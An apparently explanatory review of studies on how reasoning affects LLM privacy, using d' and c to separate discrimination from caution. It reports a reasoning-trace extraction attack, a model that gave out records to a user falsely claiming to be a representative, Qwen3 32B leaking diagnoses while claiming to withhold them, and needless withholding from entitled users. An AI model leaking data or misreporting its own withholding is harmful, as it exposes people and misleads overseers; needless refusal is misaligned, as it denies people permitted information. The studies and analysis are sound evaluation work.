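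*Leaky Thoughts* reports its privacy score as a percentage of "examples" without specifying whether these are all 4,160 prompts or only those asking for an inappropriate field, which affects the conversion to d' and c. If all prompts count, those asking for an appropriate field would be successes almost automatically, and the true hit rates would be lower than the printed scores. If half the prompts are of that kind, Llama 3.3 70B's d' would fall from 2.00 to 1.81 with reasoning training, and its c would rise from −0.75 to +0.13. The model is more willing to share after reasoning training under either reading, but it is less certain that its discrimination stays the same. Under the same assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B's gain in d' would be 0.73 instead of 0.52.

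Unequal spreads matter too, because c moved so far. If the slope were 0.7 or 1.4 instead of 1, the same shift in c would hide a real increase or decrease of about 0.3 in Llama 3.3 70B's d'.

The sample also contains only 208 different decisions, each repeated for 20 people, because the right answer depends only on the field and the scenario. If the model always decided the same way for all 20 people and the two right answers were equally common, the interval for the change in Llama 3.1 8B's d' would be about ±0.5 with different questions in the two conditions. Both conditions used the same questions, which narrows the interval, so the gain is probably real. The shift in Llama 3.3 70B's c is clear even with the wider interval.

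These comparisons don't isolate the effect of thinking. The models trained to reason have different weights from the plain ones, and s1.1 and QwQ had opposite results even though they started from the same model family. The models prompted to reason keep their weights, but their prompt adds a warning that it is of paramount importance not to leak unneeded data in any part of the output. That warning should make a model withhold more, and it may explain why DeepSeek V3 went from withholding 51% of appropriate fields to 74%. It can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B shared more.

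The scoring also has some error. A program extracted the personal data from each answer and compared them with the profile by exact match, so a correct disclosure in a slightly different format could count as withholding. An empty answer from a model that never finished thinking would also count as private.

### Making the same model think longer

Green and colleagues then varied how long three models (R1-Qwen-14B, QwQ-32B and R1-Llama-70B) reasoned, using about 640 prompts from three profiles. They used budget forcing to hold the reasoning trace at 0, 175, 350, 700 or 1,050 tokens. The models averaged 350 tokens without it.

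Increasing the thinking budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the privacy of the answers by 9.85 percentage points on average. It lowered utility by 7.8 points in R1-Qwen-14B and 3.5 in R1-Llama-70B. In QwQ-32B, utility fluctuated, falling by 0.8 points when the budget tripled. Longer thinking therefore made models share less, even though training them to reason had the opposite effect.

Green and colleagues conclude that the models became more cautious about sharing any data. The results support this, since a fall in utility with a rise in privacy means a lower c. But privacy rose by more than utility fell, so discrimination may have improved too. Whether it did depends on the models' starting scores, which the paper shows only in a chart. For example, suppose R1-Qwen-14B gained the average 9.85 points of privacy while its utility fell from 82% to 74.2%.

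| Privacy at 175 tokens (hypothetical) | Privacy at 1,050 tokens | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79.85% | +0.05 | −0.29 |
| 80% | 89.85% | +0.17 | −0.35 |
| 88% | 97.85% | +0.58 | −0.56 |

The model becomes more ready to withhold in every row, but d' could be unchanged or clearly higher. With so few prompts, the interval for a change in d' would be roughly ±0.3 in the middle row, so even the exact rates might not show whether d' rose.

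The start of the curve is more encouraging for deliberation. Turning thinking off lowered utility by 10.75 points on average, and the paper reports that privacy rose steadily with the number of thinking tokens. If that includes the step from zero, then the first 175 tokens raised hits and lowered false alarms together, which means better discrimination whatever the spreads. (Some of the gain may come only from restoring a familiar format. With thinking off, the models sometimes ignored the closed thought and started reasoning anyway.)

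The method itself may have caused some of the caution. The experimenters suggest that phrases such as "But, wait", which they inserted to prolong the thinking, led the models to reconsider and share less. A control could insert a neutral phrase such as "Continuing," at the same points.

### A permission that the model has to check

The best evidence of improved discrimination comes from a task with a clear rule. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models a confidentiality rule and the synthetic records of three people, like those a hospital portal or tax office might hold. The models could show a logged-in user only their own record and any record that named them as an authorised representative.

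In one test, the user asked for someone else's social security number and diagnosis. The user was a registered representative in 90 requests and not a registered representative in another 180. Withholding data from a registered representative is an error, so the test measured actual false alarms. Apertus (a Swiss open model), Qwen3 and Gemma 4 each use the same weights with thinking on and off. The figures in the table use the log-linear correction, applied to rounded percentages.

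| Model | Withheld from representatives, off to on | Withheld from others, off to on | d', off to on | c, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8% to 4% | 27% to 72% | 0.79 to 2.24 | +1.00 to +0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% to 0% | 67% to 94% | 2.97 to 4.07 | +1.06 to +0.51 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% to 0% | 65% to 100% | 2.93 to 5.32 | +1.08 to −0.12 |
| Apertus 8B | 36% to 48% | 51% to 67% | 0.39 to 0.50 | +0.17 to −0.19 |

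Qwen3 8B discriminated much better with thinking on, and its d' rose by 1.45, with an interval of about ±0.6. It withheld from 72% of the unauthorised users and 4% of the representatives. If thinking had only moved its threshold, it would have withheld from about 42% of the representatives at that 72% rate.

Apertus 8B mostly became more cautious. Its c fell by 0.36, give or take 0.2, while the small rise in d' could easily be chance. The other two models are harder to judge because they never refused a representative in either condition, so their values of d' depend heavily on the correction for zeros. Models that already discriminated very well could have produced the same results just by lowering their thresholds, if needless refusals stayed too rare to show up in 90 requests.

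Thinking probably helps here because it gives the model time to look up the field that decides the case. This fits Zaremba and colleagues' finding that more thinking protects models best where the rule is clear.

The gain didn't extend to every kind of unauthorised request. In another test, someone claimed to be the registered representative while logged in under a partner's name. Qwen3 8B gave out the record 89% of the time without thinking and 91% with it, and in the published example its reasoning explained away the mismatch between the names. When its d' is calculated with these requests in place of the ordinary unauthorised ones, thinking raises it only from 0.19 to 0.33. With thinking, Gemma 4 12B compared the names, and its disclosure rate fell from 84% to 3%.

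Qwen3 32B did worse on a third check with thinking than without it. When a representative was authorised to see only administrative data, the model disclosed the diagnosis in 2% of cases without thinking and 59% with it. Otroshi Shahreza notes that it usually did so while saying it was withholding the diagnosis. A judge that looked for refusals would have counted these leaks as correct withholding.

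Even a genuine refusal can reveal private information. When users asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis on file, Qwen3 32B with thinking on refused for 75% of people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. It answered "no" for most of the other people without a diagnosis. So a refusal was three times as likely when the diagnosis existed. With thinking off, the model refused for 12% and 10%, respectively, so a refusal revealed almost nothing. With thinking on, it had checked for a diagnosis before deciding whether the question was sensitive. To avoid revealing the diagnosis this way, it would have to refuse regardless of what the record contains.

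### When the test measures usefulness instead

Many privacy studies report a usefulness score alongside the leak rate. This score can reveal that an assistant refuses everything, but it rarely shows how often the assistant withheld something it should have shared.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies secrets that emerge only when an agent combines several sources. In one example, an assistant preparing an expense report finds a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter, and a search about non-compete agreements. The report for the manager needs the charge, but not the conclusion that the user may be looking for another job.

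When four models attempted 1,000 such tasks with thinking off and on, task completion stayed at about 98%, while the share of answers that revealed the sensitive conclusion fell from 89.4% with thinking off to 81.4% with it on. Every task needs some content from each essential source, so a model that withheld that content would tend to fail. The stable completion rate is therefore some evidence against a general refusal to share.

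The test doesn't measure false alarms on sensitive data, though, because no task requires the model to state a sensitive conclusion. A model that had become unwilling to mention job searches, even to a user who asked about their own, would score just as well. A matched version would also include requests from people entitled to the conclusion.

The same study shows that thinking makes privacy instructions more effective. The researchers tested three: to disclose only what the task needs, to keep to the recipient and purpose, or to follow privacy laws and policies.

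| Instruction | Leaks, thinking off | Leaks, thinking on | Completed, thinking off | Completed, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 81.4% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Only what the task needs | 87.1% | 69.8% | 98.2% | 94.2% |
| Fit the recipient and purpose | 88.0% | 71.4% | 98.7% | 94.4% |
| Follow laws and policies | 86.7% | 73.3% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

The instructions cut leaks by one to three points without thinking and by eight to twelve points with it. Two of them also lowered completion by more than three points when thinking was on, which suggests the models had begun to withhold content the tasks needed. The instruction about laws and policies didn't cause that drop.

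In *Beyond Refusal*, Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this idea, that reasoning is a "magnitude multiplier" for whatever goal the prompt sets. They gave Qwen3-8B questions that invite sensitive inferences, damaging claims about people or dangerous misinformation. With no privacy instructions, turning thinking on raised leaks from 74% to 84%. When a second stage criticised and rewrote each answer to remove sensitive content, turning thinking on lowered leaks from 47% to 42%.

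The evidence for the multiplier is thin because it comes from one model. The published percentages suggest about 200 questions per condition, so the five-point fall could be due to chance. A judge rated usefulness out of 10, based on relevance, correctness and completeness. The rating fell from 5.02 to 4.87 without the rewriting and rose from 4.03 to 4.61 with it. The rise could mean that thinking helped the model remove only what was sensitive, or just that the model wrote better answers. Because the rating combines these effects, it can't be converted into a false-alarm rate.

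A prompt can also tell the model to reason about privacy. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, asked models to work out which items were appropriate to share before completing a task, and tested them on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of privacy-sensitive situations. Leaks mostly fell, but helpfulness also fell in five of the eight models. Lan concludes that such reasoning helps models distinguish what they should share from what they shouldn't. For the five models that became less helpful, more caution would explain the results about as well. The three that became more helpful are better candidates for a real gain in discrimination, but helpfulness depends on more than whether the message contains the right data.

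Lan's training data would support a stricter test. Each of the 729 synthetic examples lists which attributes the model may and may not disclose, so a tester can count both improper disclosures and failures to share permitted information. On test examples, reinforcement learning with this dataset reduced improper disclosures in every model, while usefulness stayed about the same or rose. This suggests better discrimination, but the training changes the model's weights, so the result doesn't show what extra thinking does in an unchanged model.

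In *Privacy in Action* (2025), Qwen3-14B with a checker based on contextual integrity leaked private data in 11.76% of cases when it reasoned and 15.91% when it didn't. The paper reports that helpfulness stayed about the same with the checker. This supports using the checker, but it is little evidence of whether reasoning made the model withhold more data needlessly.

Leak rates can also understate what a model gives away, because a message can reveal a fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (2026) counts both direct disclosures and cases where the recipient can guess a sensitive attribute from the messages. Going from low to high reasoning effort cut direct disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9%, but successful guesses fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced both further, bringing direct disclosure to zero at every effort level and successful guesses to between 21%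 and 25%.

### Personal data in the reasoning trace

The figures so far count only the data revealed in the answer. A reasoning trace can contain the same data, and thinking longer gives the model more room to write them down. In *Leaky Thoughts*, prompts told the reasoning models to use placeholders such as "<age>" in their thinking. No model used a placeholder in more than about 5% of traces, and between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real item. Green and colleagues examined a sample of 100 leaking traces, and about three-quarters of the labels they assigned were for simple recollection, in which the model wrote down a detail such as the user's age while deciding whether to share it.

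Models can also reveal their reasoning traces. On average, the models continued reasoning in the visible answer in 5.55% of outputs, and s1 did so in 26.4%. An attacker could add an instruction to repeat the reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this extracted at least one item that a similar attack on the system prompt did not.

Counting leaks in the reasoning trace can reverse the conclusion about whether thinking protects privacy. In the study by Otroshi Shahreza, users asked for other people's records directly, asked for them in translation or in a summary, or offered a wrong number and invited the model to correct it. The table compares the share of replies that leaked in that study with how often the answer, the trace or both revealed the secret in the study by Qiao and colleagues.

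| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, answer or trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential records, Qwen3 8B | 55% | 42% | 65% |
| Confidential records, Apertus 8B | 69% | 79% | 87% |
| Combining sources, four models | 89.4% | 81.4% | 92.4% |

For Qwen3 8B, thinking raises the hit rate from 45% to 58% if only the answer counts, but lowers it to 35% if the trace counts too. If the false-alarm rate stayed constant, d' would rise by 0.33 in the first case and fall by 0.26 in the second. Counting the trace also turns the gain that Qiao and colleagues report into a small loss. With thinking on, Gemma 4 12B never leaked a record in its answers to these requests, but it exposed one in 16% of replies when the trace was counted.

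More thinking widens this gap. When Green and colleagues raised the thinking budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the answers became more private, but the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 percentage points. If someone can read the trace and it always includes the requested item, the system reveals that item in every setting, so its d' is zero however well the model chooses its answers.

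Whether to count disclosures in the trace depends on who can read it, which is a question of contextual integrity. In *Leaky Thoughts*, the data belong to the user whom the assistant serves. The user can read them in the trace without harm, but the restaurant or travel site the assistant deals with should not see them. In the hospital portal, the user reading the trace may not be entitled to the record. Even a hidden trace can stay in logs or return to the model in a later turn. When Otroshi Shahreza removed the record but left Olmo 3 7B Think's earlier reasoning in the conversation, the model repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 follow-up answers.

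A tester should list who can see the answer and who can see the trace, then calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each reader. There is usually no trace with thinking off, so leaving traces out of the comparison favours thinking.

In the confidential-records test, telling models to keep personal data out of their reasoning didn't significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any model. Green and colleagues instead let the model finish thinking, replaced every personal item in the trace with a placeholder, and then had the model answer.

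This edit raised the privacy of the answers by 3.1 points on average but lowered utility by 8.1 points. Converting each model's scores to d' shows that discrimination fell in six of the eight reasoning models, by up to 0.33. Some of the loss may come from copying. A model could include an age in its answer but copy the placeholder instead of giving the number, and the scoring program would count that as withholding. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which tend to take personal details from the prompt instead of the trace, lost little or no utility. For the others, replacing the placeholders in their answers with the original details would show how much of the loss came from changes in which details they shared.
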